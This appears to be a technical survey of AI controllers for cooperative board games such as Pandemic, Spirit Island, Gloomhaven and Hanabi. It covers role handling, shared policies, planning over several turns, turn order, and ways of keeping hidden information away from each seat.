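| Operations expert | Builds research stations without spending a card, and once a turn can fly from a station to any city by discarding any city card | Cost |
| Researcher | Can give any city card to a player in the same city | Cost, since players travel less to exchange cards |
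| Medic | Removes all cubes of one colour in a single action and, once the team has cured that disease, clears them without using an action | Effect |
| Quarantine specialist | Prevents new cubes and outbreaks in the current city and its neighbours, except during set-up | Effect |
| Contingency planner | Takes a used event card from the discard pile and keeps it for one more use | Timing, since players may use event cards at any moment |
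| Dispatcher | Moves other players' pawns as if they were the dispatcher's own, and can send any pawn to a city where another pawn stands | Whose pawn moves |

Programmers don't always implement these rules in the same way. In Sauma Chacón's program, as in the printed game, the researcher must be in the same city as the player who receives the card. In the 2021 version by Sfikas and Liapis, the researcher can be anywhere, as long as the other player is in the city named on the card. A researcher in Tokyo could give the Lagos card to a player in Lagos, but not to a player in Tokyo. Results for the role in one program therefore may not hold in the other.

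### How a controller takes account of roles

The operations expert mainly affects the move generator, the part of the program that lists the available moves. Sfikas and Liapis's program lists building a station only in cities whose cards the player holds for most players, but in every city without a station for the operations expert. A program that includes the role's special flight must also record whether the player has used it this turn.

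The scientist needs four cards to cure a disease instead of five, and this number is a constant in both the move generator and the evaluation function. Suppose the researcher holds two blue cards and the scientist holds one. The team's ability to cure blue is then 2/5, or 0.4, based on the researcher's hand. If the researcher passes one blue card to the scientist, the most blue cards in any hand is still two, but the score rises to 2/4, or 0.5, because the scientist needs only four.

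This constant can also change whether the controller collects cards or treats diseases. In Sfikas and Liapis's best mixed score, one more card in the best hand of a colour normally counts for slightly less than one cube of the scarcest colour (0.019 against 0.021), but in the scientist's hand it counts for 0.024. Other things being equal, the controller will therefore choose the card over the cube only if the card goes to the scientist.

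The medic needs no special term in the evaluation function. When the medic treats a city with three cubes, the forward model returns a map with three fewer cubes, and the score rises. The ability to clear cubes of a cured disease without an action is harder to use well, because the medic can clear several cities by passing through them. A macro-action that always takes the shortest route may miss a slightly longer one that would clear more cities.

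To represent the quarantine specialist, the forward model has to check where that pawn is before it places any cube. The role's benefit appears only when the program simulates infections, which Sauma Chacón's A* planner doesn't do until it has finished searching. The search therefore doesn't count the cubes that the role will prevent, and it may miss some of the best positions for the pawn.

### Why researchers left out roles and event cards

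The dispatcher adds many more possible moves. Suppose an ordinary player has seven options, including four moves to neighbouring cities. In a four-player game, the dispatcher could also make about four such moves with each of the other three pawns, and could send any of the four pawns to up to three cities where another pawn stands. That makes 7 + 12 + 12 = 31 options, even without flights. Four actions would then give about 920,000 possible sequences instead of 2,400. With two players, there would be 13 options and about 29,000 sequences.

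Event cards are difficult to plan for because players can use them outside their own turns, even between the steps of an epidemic, so a planner would have to consider them at many more points in the game. Some also offer many choices, such as placing a research station in any city. Sauma Chacón removed all the event cards for these reasons, and then removed the contingency planner because that role's ability is to reuse event cards. Sfikas and Liapis left out the event cards, the dispatcher and the contingency planner to simplify the game.

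The two programs differ in their fourth role. Sauma Chacón dropped the operations expert because of its special flight. At a research station with four different city cards, the role has 188 possible flights (47 destinations times four cards to discard). It can also build stations without discarding a card, so it will often be at one. Sfikas and Liapis could keep the role more easily because their macro-actions mainly cover journeys that end in something useful. They left out the quarantine specialist instead, and said they had chosen four roles with clearly different specialities: building, treating, sharing cards and curing.

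Removing the event cards makes the game harder. The team loses five powerful actions and some time, because the player deck is shorter. In an easy four-player game, the deck has 44 cards after the deal instead of 49, and the players can take actions on 23 turns instead of 25. The epidemics are also slightly closer together.

Removing roles may make the game easier, depending on which ones remain. The scientist had a large effect on the A* planner's results, and it appears more often when players choose from fewer roles that include it. If two players choose at random from all seven roles, the scientist appears in about 29% of games, compared with 50% if they choose from only four. In a four-player game, the proportion rises from 57% to 100%.

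### Win rates by role combination

Sauma Chacón assigned roles at random and reported how often the A* planner won with each combination in 2020. The rates below are for the easy setting of four epidemics. (The six pairs average 34.5%, which is close to the planner's overall rate of 34.27% at that setting. With five epidemics it won only 17.63% of two-player games.)

| Two players | Win rate | Three players | Win rate |
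|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, medic | 49.50% | Scientist, researcher, medic | 31.33% |
| Scientist, quarantine specialist | 44.62% | Scientist, researcher, quarantine specialist | 30.16% |
| Scientist, researcher | 44.10% | Researcher, quarantine specialist, medic | 16.44% |
| Researcher, medic | 29.98% | Scientist, quarantine specialist, medic | 8.90% |
| Researcher, quarantine specialist | 26.21% | | |
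| Quarantine specialist, medic | 12.36% | | |

With two players, the planner won about 46% of games with the scientist and 23% without it. A team can win with 16 cards instead of 20 if the scientist makes all four cures. The quarantine specialist and medic did worst because neither role helps the team find a cure. Sauma Chacón points out that both are mainly useful for fighting infections.

The scientist and quarantine specialist won 44.62% of their games as a pair. Their win rate fell to 8.90% when the medic joined them, but only to 30.16% when the researcher joined instead. The quarantine specialist, medic and researcher won 16.44% of their games, almost twice the rate of the team that had the scientist in place of the researcher.

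Sauma Chacón attributes this to each player having fewer turns in a three-player game, which makes a role that eases cooperation more valuable. The cards are also spread over more hands, so the scientist less often draws enough of one colour without help. If this explanation is right, a controller shouldn't give each role a fixed value, because the value depends on the other roles and the number of players.

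The medic did slightly better than the quarantine specialist in every comparison where the other roles were the same. But each pair played only about 500 games, and no single difference is large enough to rule out chance. The planner also didn't consider new infections during its search, which could explain some of the gap. Sauma Chacón attributes the medic's advantage to its ability to clear cured diseases without using actions. This fits the results, since the difference was largest when the scientist was the partner.

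In their paper on the 2022 Pandemic competition for the TAG framework, Gaina and colleagues name the scientist and the medic as the most dominant roles. These two were also the A* planner's best pair, but the evidence is weaker for the medic than for the scientist. The planner won an average of 33% of games across pairs that included the researcher and 31% across pairs that included the medic. In three-player games, the researcher mattered more than either the scientist or the medic.

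The best role depends partly on the controller, and the two programs may have differed in how well they used the researcher. If the programs in the competition modelled their teammates as moving at random, as the framework's 2020 programs did, they would have gained little from a role that makes card exchanges easier.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the choice of four roles raised the planner's win rate. If the players drew from all seven roles, and pairs with the scientist still won 46% of their games and all other pairs 23%, the overall rate for two players would be about 30% instead of 34%. This assumes that the missing roles are about as useful as the researcher, medic and quarantine specialist, which nobody seems to have tested.

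### One learned policy for every role

For a controller that learns, programmers often prefer to use one neural network for all the roles instead of a separate network for each. Researchers call this parameter sharing. Much of what the controller has to learn, such as the routes between cities and the likely infections, is the same for every role, and a single network can learn it from every player's turns.

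A shared network can fail badly if it can't tell the players apart. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with a small game:

1. An even number n of players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team wins if the first half of the players all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round.
2. The players all follow the same policy and see the same thing, so each chooses 0 with the same probability θ.
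3. Each winning combination has n/2 zeros and n/2 ones, and therefore has probability θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ². There are two such combinations, so the team's chance of winning is 2[θ(1 − θ)]ⁿᐟ².
4. The product θ(1 − θ) is largest when θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best possible chance is therefore 2 × (1/4)ⁿᐟ² = 2/2ⁿ.

With four players, this is 2/16, or 12.5%. With eight, it is less than 1%. Players who could follow different policies would win every time.

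Adding a role label to the network's input solves the problem. Suppose that 0 means treating diseases and 1 means collecting cards, and that the four seats are, in order, the medic, the quarantine specialist, the researcher and the scientist. The network can then choose 0 for the first two roles and 1 for the other two, and the team always wins. Pandemic never gives two players the same role, so the label also distinguishes the seats.

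The 12.5% applies only when the players choose at the same time. If they took turns and could see the earlier choices, the second player could copy the first, and the third and fourth could choose the opposite. The team would then win every time without labels. Pandemic is played in turns, so a shared policy would avoid this problem, but it would still need each player's role as an input. For example, a player with four red cards at a research station can cure the disease immediately if they are the scientist, but needs a fifth card in any other role.

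Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, in principle, one shared policy can match every player's own best policy if it is told which player it is controlling. They attach a label i to everything that player i observes, so no two players have the same input. If πᵢ(ω, a) is the probability that player i's best policy chooses action a after observation ω, the shared policy π can be defined by π((ω, i), a) = πᵢ(ω, a).

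Different roles may also have different actions. Kuba and colleagues say this limits shared networks, which they say require every player to have the same actions. Terry and colleagues avoid this limitation by giving the network one output for every action that any player can take, and ignoring the outputs the current player can't use. *Specializing Inter-Agent Communication in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information*, a 2020 paper, uses the same method and also leaves the unavailable actions out of the error that the network learns from. In Pandemic, the network could have outputs for moving other players' pawns and use them only on the dispatcher's turn.

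A language model can be given its role in its instructions. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) describes a modified game of Pandemic in which the prompt assigns the model the role of scientist and includes the rule that a scientist needs only four cards.

### When a label isn't enough

Terry and colleagues proved that a good shared policy exists, but training may not find it. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two simple games. One rewards players for choosing different actions, and the other rewards them for choosing the same action. The table gives the average reward with four players.

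| Policies | Different actions rewarded | Same action rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Shared network, no label | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Shared network with a label | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The label helped the shared network when the players needed to do different things, but separate networks still did much better. When the players needed to act alike, the label made the shared network worse.

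Tessera and colleagues trace much of the problem to conflicting updates during training. If two players see similar positions but should act differently, a change to the network that improves one player's choice can make the other's worse. They tested this by giving a shared network the label but not the position. The conflict almost disappeared, and the network was better at choosing different actions than one that received both. This supports their explanation, though such a network would be useless in Pandemic, where a player has to see the board.

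One solution is a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It takes a player's label and produces a policy network for that player, which takes the position as input. The players still learn from one another because they share the hypernetwork. Across 22 test scenarios with up to 30 players, this method performed about as well as six alternatives, while allowing players to behave as differently as they could with separate networks.

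Pandemic seems likely to cause the same conflict. All the players see the same board, but the medic may need to treat a city while the scientist should go to a research station. A shared network with a role label is still a reasonable first attempt, since the experiment with four players used very small networks and a game designed to make specialisation difficult. If the roles all learn to play in much the same way, a programmer could try a hypernetwork or separate networks.

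Separate networks have their own coordination problem, because changes that would each help alone can do harm when made together. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, the reward is the product of two players' numbers, which initially average −0.25 and 0.25. If each player can change their average by up to 1, the first player's best change is to raise theirs to 0.75, and the second's is to lower theirs to −0.75. Either change alone would raise the expected reward from −0.06 to 0.19, but both together lower it to −0.56. Kuba and colleagues therefore update the players one after another. Once the first player has moved to 0.75, the second player's best change is to move up to 1.25, which raises the expected reward to 0.94. A programmer could update the networks for different Pandemic roles in the same way.

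### Describing abilities instead of naming roles

A network that has learned what to do for the label "medic" has no basis for playing a role it has never seen. *CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each team member by its abilities. In its firefighting task, simulated robots have different speeds and water capacities, and each robot's policy receives the abilities of the whole team. Teammates' abilities would matter in Pandemic too, because the medic's decision to pass on a card may depend on whether the scientist is there to receive it.

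Fu and colleagues trained three kinds of shared network, then tested them on robots with abilities outside the training range. With one common reinforcement-learning method, the average success rate in the firefighting task was 15% for a network that wasn't told the abilities, 43% for one that received them as extra inputs, and 68% for one that used them in a hypernetwork. On familiar teams, the last two both succeeded 71% of the time, so the hypernetwork did better than extra inputs in this task only with unfamiliar teams. The results varied considerably between training runs, however.

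Some Pandemic roles would fit this approach well. Each role's description could include the number of cards needed for a cure, the number of cubes removed by one treatment and the number of cards needed to build a station. A designer might then be able to test a new role that cures with three cards without retraining the network. The dispatcher is harder, because a network trained only with roles that move their own pawns would have had no training in moving other players' pawns. The robots in the experiment differed only in how much of each ability they had.

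A controller could also share a network among similar roles and use separate networks for less similar ones. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of difference between agents, measures them, and uses the measurements to adjust how much the agents share during training. Hu, Pu and colleagues report that this adapts better than other ways of sharing. In Pandemic, the medic and the quarantine specialist may be less suited to a shared network than their common job of fighting infections suggests, because the medic has to reach existing cubes, while the quarantine specialist should arrive before cubes appear.

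## Turn order and plans that span several turns

The medic can clear a city alone, but passing a card usually takes two players' turns, and the wait between those turns depends on the seating order. A controller has to plan both turns together, even though new cards will appear before the second one.

### A card handover across two turns

Suppose the medic is in Chicago with the Manila card, and the scientist is in Hong Kong with three other red cards, one short of a cure. Atlanta and Hong Kong have research stations, and the scientist moves straight after the medic. The team can cure the red disease like this:

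1. The medic drives to Atlanta, travels between the research stations to Hong Kong, drives to Manila and waits there.
2. The medic draws two player cards and turns over two infection cards.
3. The scientist drives to Manila, takes the card, drives back to Hong Kong and cures the disease, which uses all four actions.

The medic could fly straight to Manila in one action, but only by discarding the card that the scientist needs.

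The medic and the scientist must both be in Manila for the card to change hands, so if only one of them goes, that player has wasted a turn. Under the evaluation function that Sfikas and Liapis used, the score rises only when the card changes hands, not when a player reaches the right city. A controller that considered the medic's turn alone would therefore almost always find a better move than going to Manila.

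New infections can also interrupt the plan. Suppose one more outbreak would lose the game, and the infection cards drawn after the medic's turn put a third cube on Kolkata, next to Hong Kong. The scientist can go to Kolkata, remove a cube, and go back through Hong Kong to Manila, but then has no action left to take the card. The medic has to give it to the scientist on their next turn, and the scientist cures the disease on the turn after that. In a four-player game, this delays the cure by four turns, during which the players draw eight more cards from a deck that started with about 44.

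The seating order affects how likely this is. If the other two players moved between the medic and the scientist, the team would turn over six infection cards before the scientist's turn instead of two. If a full city's card is among the 12 in the top layer of the infection deck, that raises the chance of an outbreak in the city from 1/6 to 1/2.

RHEA also has a problem with handovers because it keeps only the first macro-action of each plan. When the scientist's turn comes, the new search starts from the priority list, which puts any reachable city with three cubes ahead of the medic waiting in Manila. Sfikas and Liapis suggest keeping such plans intact when the next search begins, and cite planners for other games that reuse earlier plans. A cautious version would score the old and new plans on fresh shuffles and start from the better one.

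The search includes a card exchange only if it immediately raises the team's ability to cure a disease. Suppose the researcher has three red cards and the scientist has one. Three passes would give the scientist all four, enough for a cure. But the first pass lowers the score for red from 3/5 to 2/4, so the search excludes it. The search does include the opposite exchange, which gives the researcher four cards and leaves the team waiting for a fifth. Sfikas and Liapis think this rule probably explains why their controller rarely exchanged cards, although it did so almost twice as often as the priority list.

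### Changing two turns at once

RHEA can find the handover in Manila only if it changes the medic's turn and the scientist's turn in the same step. If it changes only one, the new plan usually scores worse than the old one, and the controller discards it before trying the other change.

How often two given turns change together depends on the mutation rate, the probability that RHEA alters each turn of the plan. At 0%, a safeguard still alters one random turn, so two turns never change together. At 50%, any given pair changes together a quarter of the time. At 100%, every turn changes. Sfikas and Liapis tried these three rates and three that fell gradually during the search. They played 1,000 games with each from their ten chosen positions.

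| Mutation rate | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% |
| 50% falling to 0% | 25.6% |
| 50% | 31.4% |
| 75% falling to 25% | 31.4% |
| 100% | 34.9% |
| 100% falling to 50% | 35.1% |

Small mutations were expected to guide the search more smoothly, but the result was the opposite. The proposed explanation is that some activities take more than one turn. If a mutation sends one player to wait for a card but doesn't change the partner's turn, the trip is wasted. New research stations cause a similar problem, because the other players keep their old routes unless mutations change those too. The controller with the highest win rate exchanged cards 32% more often than the one that never won, and built stations 17% more often.

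The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Every version had 100 generations, so a higher rate also let the controller try more changes in total. A version that altered two unrelated turns each time might have improved as well. A more direct test would add a mutation that writes both halves of a card exchange together and change nothing else. Chance could also account for much of the small gap between 31.4% and 35.1%, but the improvement from 19.5% to 31.4% is not in doubt.

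### How many turns to look ahead

Sfikas and Liapis first chose a horizon of five turns because, in a four-player game, that gives every player one turn and the current player a second. They later tested other horizons, with 100 generations per decision. The figures for 15 turns below are calculated from the relative decreases they reported.

| Shuffles per plan | Best horizon | Win rate at best horizon | Win rate at 15 turns |
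|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 turns | 40.6% | about 24% |
| 80 | 5 turns | 47% | about 31% |

Performance drops sharply at long horizons in both rows. A 15-turn plan made at the start of an easy game covers at least 30 infection cards and two epidemics. Many of the planned moves will no longer suit the board when their turn comes, and the search has 100 generations to improve three times as many turns as in a five-turn plan. With ten shuffles, the controller lost many more games to outbreaks and cube shortages at horizons beyond five turns. Using more shuffles made the drop smaller because it gave a better estimate of the risks.

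The exact best horizon is less certain. With ten shuffles, horizons of four and five turns won about 38% of games, close to the 40.6% for three. With 80 shuffles, four and six turns came very close to five. The settings that won 47% of games won 44.7% in a separate experiment, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring horizons may be chance.

With a short horizon, a controller can miss the benefit of a handover. If it plans three turns, starting with the medic's, it reaches the scientist's turn only if no more than one other player moves between them. Otherwise it simulates the medic's trip to Manila but not the exchange, and gives the trip no credit. A controller could use a short horizon for fighting infections and a longer one for a few possible handovers, but it would have to score both on the same scale.

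In preliminary tests, Sfikas and Liapis got poor results when they simply let RHEA start journeys that it couldn't finish in the same turn. They concluded that the search would need far more computing to handle the extra options.

### What happened when the roles changed places

In the printed game, the player holding the city card with the largest population goes first. In 2020, Sfikas and Liapis tested the effect of turn order by randomizing the order of the roles for each game played from their ten starting positions. In a separate test, they kept the order of the roles and reshuffled the hidden decks. The table gives the fall in each controller's win rate.

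| Change | Priority list | RHEA |
|---|---|---|
| Roles in random order | 68% | 25% |
| Hidden decks reshuffled | 84% | 50% |

These falls are relative. If they apply to the overall averages, reordering the roles lowered the priority list's average from 8.3% to about 3% and RHEA's from 29.3% to about 22%.

The original order was not necessarily a good one. Sfikas and Liapis picked the ten positions from those on which the priority list did best, and the priority list had always played the operations expert first, then the medic, the researcher and the scientist. A position could therefore have been selected because its cards happened to suit that order.

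For example, the player in the fourth seat draws the seventh and eighth cards of the deck, then the fifteenth and sixteenth. If all four are red, a scientist in that seat can cure the red disease alone, while any other role would need a fifth red card. Changing the turn order would make these selected games harder even if every order were equally good with freshly shuffled decks.

The selection also affects the comparison between the two controllers, because luck had helped the priority list more and its results could therefore fall further. Still, RHEA won 12% of games when both the roles and the decks were random, and in the harder conditions it won up to 20 times as often as the list. RHEA clearly depended less on favourable cards, but the 68% and 25% figures can't show exactly how much less.

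A fair test of turn order would shuffle new decks for every game and compare all 24 orders of four roles, made up of six arrangements around the table with four possible starting players each. Sfikas and Liapis ran 10,000 random four-player games on the easy setting in 2021 but reported only the overall win rate. Dividing those games by turn order would provide about 400 for each order, enough to detect a large effect but not a difference of two or three percentage points.

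### Why more players make planning harder

Adding players hardly changes the number of turns in a game of Pandemic, so each player gets fewer turns. The table shows this for easy games without event cards. It also gives Sauma Chacón's 2020 win rates for the A* planner and for a version that tried to predict what the other players would do.

| Players | Turns per player | A* planner | Version that predicted goals |
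|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 or 12 | 34.27% | 34.00% |
| 3 | 7 or 8 | 21.73% | 18.07% |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 15.60% | 12.07% |

On the medium setting, the A* planner's win rate fell even more steeply, from 17.63% with two players to 5.13% with four. Sauma Chacón had not expected more players to make the game harder, and gives two reasons in the thesis: more cooperation is needed, and in a four-player game each player waits three turns before acting again, by which time the board is hard to predict.

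The second version used the previous player's last turn to infer whether that player was trying to survive or to cure a disease, and assumed that the player would continue. This made no difference with two players but lowered the win rate by more than three percentage points with three or four. Sauma Chacón's explanation is that players reconsider their goals every turn because so much has changed since the last one, so a prediction that is two or three turns old is often wrong.

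This is also a reason for caution about keeping old plans intact, as Sfikas and Liapis suggest, although the two ideas differ. Sauma Chacón's program relied on guessing what the next program would choose. A single controller can send the scientist to Manila itself, so its prediction comes true unless it changes the plan.

RHEA's 2021 results follow the same pattern at every difficulty. In the smaller 2020 study, however, both RHEA and the priority list did better with three players than with two in easy games. Sfikas and Liapis thought three roles might complement each other better than two. The 2021 results are stronger evidence because they come from 10,000 entirely random games for each combination of players and difficulty, while the 2020 games kept parts of the ten selected positions.

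RHEA's advantage over the priority list also grew with the number of players. In the 2021 games, RHEA won three to six times as often as the list with two players, and 7.6 to 20 times as often with three. This may be because planning across several players' turns matters more when there are more players, but the list won so few of the harder games that the largest ratios are imprecise.

### Improving one seat at a time

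If three seats each have ten options, a controller that compares every combination must evaluate 1,000. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) describes a method that evaluates only 30. It starts from a base policy, which can be any simple rule for playing every seat, such as the priority list. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the choices the base policy would make for the three seats.

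1. The controller tries all ten options for the first seat, with the other seats choosing b₂ and b₃. It scores each by simulating the rest of the game with the base policy, and keeps the best, a₁.
2. It tries all ten options for the second seat, with a₁ and b₃ fixed, and keeps the best, a₂.
3. It does the same for the third seat, with a₁ and a₂ fixed, and gets a₃.

Let W be the team's chance of winning if the seats make the given choices now and follow the base policy afterwards. Since the base policy's own choice is always among the ten options, no step can make things worse:

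W(b₁, b₂, b₃) ≤ W(a₁, b₂, b₃) ≤ W(a₁, a₂, b₃) ≤ W(a₁, a₂, a₃)

Bertsekas proves by induction that a controller that repeats this at every decision does at least as well as the base policy over the whole game. The proof assumes exact values of W. A Pandemic controller would have to estimate them from simulated shuffles, so it could sometimes choose an option that scored well only by luck.

In one of Bertsekas's examples, two spiders on a line try to catch two flies as quickly as possible. Under the base policy, each spider heads for the nearest fly, so both may chase the same one. The method sends them in opposite directions, because the first spider's simulations show that its partner will catch the nearer fly. It could also help two Pandemic players who would otherwise both head for the same infected city.

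Each player's move has to take account of the choices already made for the others. If two players are about to treat the same city and each move is chosen on the assumption that the other player will still go, both may leave to collect cards instead. Bertsekas gives a small example of this kind in which the team does worse than under the base policy.

A controller that evaluates 30 options may play as well as one that evaluates 1,000. In Bertsekas's sample computations with spiders and a fly on a grid, the two approaches did about equally well, though he says that neither is better in general. *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020) applies the approach with fewer evaluations to teams of repair robots that can't observe the full state. A controller facing hidden decks could do the same by using the known probabilities of the cards.

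### Where the method gets stuck

Any search that changes one seat's plan at a time can get stuck, and this method is no exception. Suppose the team's chance of winning depends on the medic's and the scientist's next turns as follows, with both turns fixed in advance:

| | Scientist treats a city | Scientist goes to Manila |
|---|---|---|
| Medic treats a city | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Medic goes to Manila | 0.22 | 0.40 |

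If the base policy has both players treat, the controller changes neither turn, because sending either player to Manila alone lowers the chance of winning, even though sending both would raise it to 0.40. Bertsekas gives an example with the same structure and notes that such positions can be hard to escape.

Bertsekas suspects that at least one seat can usually improve a base policy somewhere, because people choose base policies for their simplicity. That may be right, but the method can improve many other moves and still miss one that a particular handover needs, such as the trip to Manila. RHEA with a 0% mutation rate also changes one turn at a time, and it did much worse than the versions that could change several.

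One solution is to change the moves of two seats at a time. With four seats and ten options each, improving one seat at a time takes 40 evaluations, and trying every combination takes 10,000. There are six pairs of seats with 100 combinations each, so trying every pair of changes to the base plan takes 600. In Pandemic, a controller could reduce this further by testing only pairs of moves that complete a card exchange. Bertsekas mentions searching over groups of seats but warns that it is not guaranteed to succeed.

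A base policy that reacts to earlier moves can also help. Once the medic is waiting in Manila, the priority list will usually send the scientist there, unless the scientist can cure a disease or reach a city with three cubes. A simulation of the medic's trip would then include the exchange, so the controller would count its value without having to change the scientist's turn separately. RHEA can miss the exchange because its plan fixes the scientist's moves in advance. This is a good reason to test the method in Pandemic, which nobody seems to have done.

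### Which seat to improve first

A controller can improve the players' plans in a different order from the one they play in. For example, it can plan the scientist's next turn first and then look for a way to get the medic there in time.

This order can affect the result. Suppose the starting plan in the table above sends the medic to Manila while the scientist treats a city, for a chance of 0.22. If the controller improves the medic's turn first, it has the medic treat a city instead and stops at 0.30. If it improves the scientist's turn first, it sends the scientist to Manila too and reaches 0.40.

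Four seats can be put in 24 orders. Trying them all with ten options per seat would take 960 evaluations, or 640 if the controller reused results for orders that begin with the same seats. *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (Emanuelsson, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues, 2022) uses random orders instead. Its program improves the moves one robot at a time in a random order, then checks whether the result is good enough, for instance by comparing its estimated cost with a target. If it isn't, the program tries another order. When an order is acceptable, the program tries it first at the next step.

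In simulations with up to 200 robots, reshuffling the order in which robots chose their paths succeeded more often than the method without reshuffling. Warehouse robots mostly need to keep out of each other's way, so it helps to let a different robot choose first. Changing the order wouldn't help the team in the table if both players started by treating cities, because no single change improves that plan in any order. A Pandemic controller would also need to rescore the best few results on new shuffles of the cards, since the highest of 24 noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

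### Games with simultaneous turns or a free order

In Spirit Island, the players choose their powers at the same time and can discuss them freely. Dized's *Sequence of play*, part of an online guide to the rules, describes table talk as probably necessary for winning. Fast powers take effect before the invaders act, and slow powers afterwards. According to Dized's *Fast Power Phase*, the players can use their fast powers in any order, as long as they finish one before starting another.

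The controller has to choose both the powers and their order. Suppose one spirit can push a town into a neighbouring land, and another can do two damage to every invader in that neighbouring land, which is enough to destroy a town. The town is destroyed only if the push comes first. With one fast power for each of four spirits, there are 24 possible orders, and with two each there are 40,320. Many of these orders give the same result, since two powers that affect distant lands can usually swap places, so the controller needs to compare orders only among powers that affect one another.

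The controller can choose powers one spirit at a time, as in Bertsekas's method, and then search for a good order to use them in. But the two decisions are connected, because a push may be worth choosing only if another spirit will attack afterwards. The simulation should therefore put the powers in a sensible order before it scores each choice. *Spirit Island PnP Rules* (Reuss, 2015), an early version by the game's designer, lets players skip a power if the board has changed. They don't get back the energy they spent on it, but they keep the elements the card provides, which can strengthen other powers, so a plan that fails halfway may still have some value.

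In Gloomhaven, a game about fighting monsters, players choose their order indirectly. The *Gloomhaven Rulebook (2nd Edition)* has each player secretly select two cards and make one of them the leading card. Characters act in order of the numbers on their leading cards, lowest first. The players turn over the monsters' cards only after choosing their own, so a monster may act between two characters meant to act one after the other. If two players' leading cards tie, they compare their other cards. If those also tie, the players can choose who goes first, according to Dized's *Ties*.

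A player with ten cards has 45 possible pairs and can lead with either card, which makes 90 choices. Four such players have about 66 million combinations, while choosing for one player at a time takes 360 evaluations per pass through the group. The numbers on the cards limit which of the 24 possible turn orders the four characters can use, and the best card for an attack may have a number that makes the character act too late. The controller has to consider each action and its timing together, and average over the cards the monsters might reveal.

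Gloomhaven isn't a pure shared-outcome game, because characters also have personal goals. Players normally can't reveal the exact numbers on their cards, so a program that sees every hand and chooses all the cards is playing the solo variant. For that variant, the rulebook raises the monsters' level and the damage from traps by one, on the grounds that one person who controls several characters can coordinate them better.

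## Games that forbid players to share what they know

A controller that sees everything in Hanabi, The Crew or Codenames is solving a much easier puzzle than the one the rules set.

### What the players may tell each other

A Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card in the stacks. They can see all the hands except their own. A player's turn consists of one of these actions:

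- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card without looking at it first. If it doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

Under Hanabi's published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores nothing, though some researchers count the points it had already made. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need.

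In The Crew, players see only their own hands. They must follow suit if they can, and the highest card of the suit wins the trick unless somebody plays a trump. Each task names a card that a particular player must win. To help the others plan, a player can show one card and mark it as their highest, lowest or only card of its suit.

In Codenames, one player on each team has a key that shows which of 25 words belong to the team. That player gives a clue of one word and a number, and the teammates guess. In Codenames: Duet, a version for two, the players win or lose together. Each player has a different key showing nine of the 15 words they need to find, and three words are on both keys.

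### Legal moves that leak information

A controller can cheat while making only legal moves. Hanabi lets players play any card in their hand, even one they know nothing about. A controller that reads every hand can therefore play a white 1 for a player who has received no hints. A record of the game would show only legal moves, even though the controller chose the card using information the player didn't have.

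The same thing can happen in The Crew. Suppose Ana has to win the green 9, which Ben holds. If Ben leads it, she can win the trick only with a trump, which she may not play while she has a green card. Ben doesn't know what Ana holds, but a controller that reads both hands can have him wait to lead the 9 until she has a trump and no green cards.

To check that a player's move depends only on what that player has seen, a programmer can stop the game, replace the hidden cards with others that fit everything the player has observed, and have the program choose the move again using the same random numbers. If the move changes, hidden information is affecting the choice.

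It is safer to keep the hidden cards away from the seat's policy altogether:

1. A referee program stores the full position, including every hand and the deck.
2. When a seat has to move, the referee prepares a view for that seat. In Hanabi, this contains the teammates' cards, the hints so far, the stacks, the discards, and the remaining tokens and lives.
3. The seat's policy receives this view, together with any notes that the same seat made on earlier turns, and returns a move.
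4. The referee carries out the move and updates each seat's view with what the rules allow it to see.

In the Hanabi experiments in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), one policy plays both seats, but each copy receives only its own seat's observations and has its own private memory.

The seats may share anything the programmer settles before the deal, such as their code, their conventions and a list of random numbers, but not notes that one of them makes after seeing the cards. Timing can leak information too. Bard and colleagues point out that people playing Hanabi can learn from a partner's eye movements or how long the partner takes to decide. A controller should therefore not tell one seat how long another spent searching.

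A search that starts from the real position can again give players information the rules hide from them. When the controller simulates the rest of a Hanabi game for one player, it has to deal that player a possible hand in each simulation, and the simulated partners must also act only on what they would see. Otherwise, the simulated partners will know which cards to play without a hint.

Codenames needs a further restriction, because its rules require clues to relate to the meaning of the words. Two seats with separate views could break this rule, without either seeing the other's key, by agreeing on a code in which each clue stands for a set of positions on the grid. Nine words can be chosen from 25 in about two million ways. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and the numbers 1 to 9 gives 450,000 possible clues, so a single clue could narrow the two million down to four or five.

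### The common-information method

In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) give a general way to plan for a team whose members each have private information. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the members share. The coordinator can't name the best move because it may depend on private information, so it gives each member a rule for choosing a move based on that information.

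In a turn-based game such as Hanabi, the method works like this:

1. Separate the common information from the private information. The hints, stacks, discards and past moves are common to everyone. In a two-player game, each seat's private information is the partner's hand.
2. Let the coordinator use the common information to assign a probability to every possible arrangement of the hidden cards. These probabilities are its belief.
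3. Have it choose a rule for the seat that moves next. The rule gives one action for each private observation the seat might have made.
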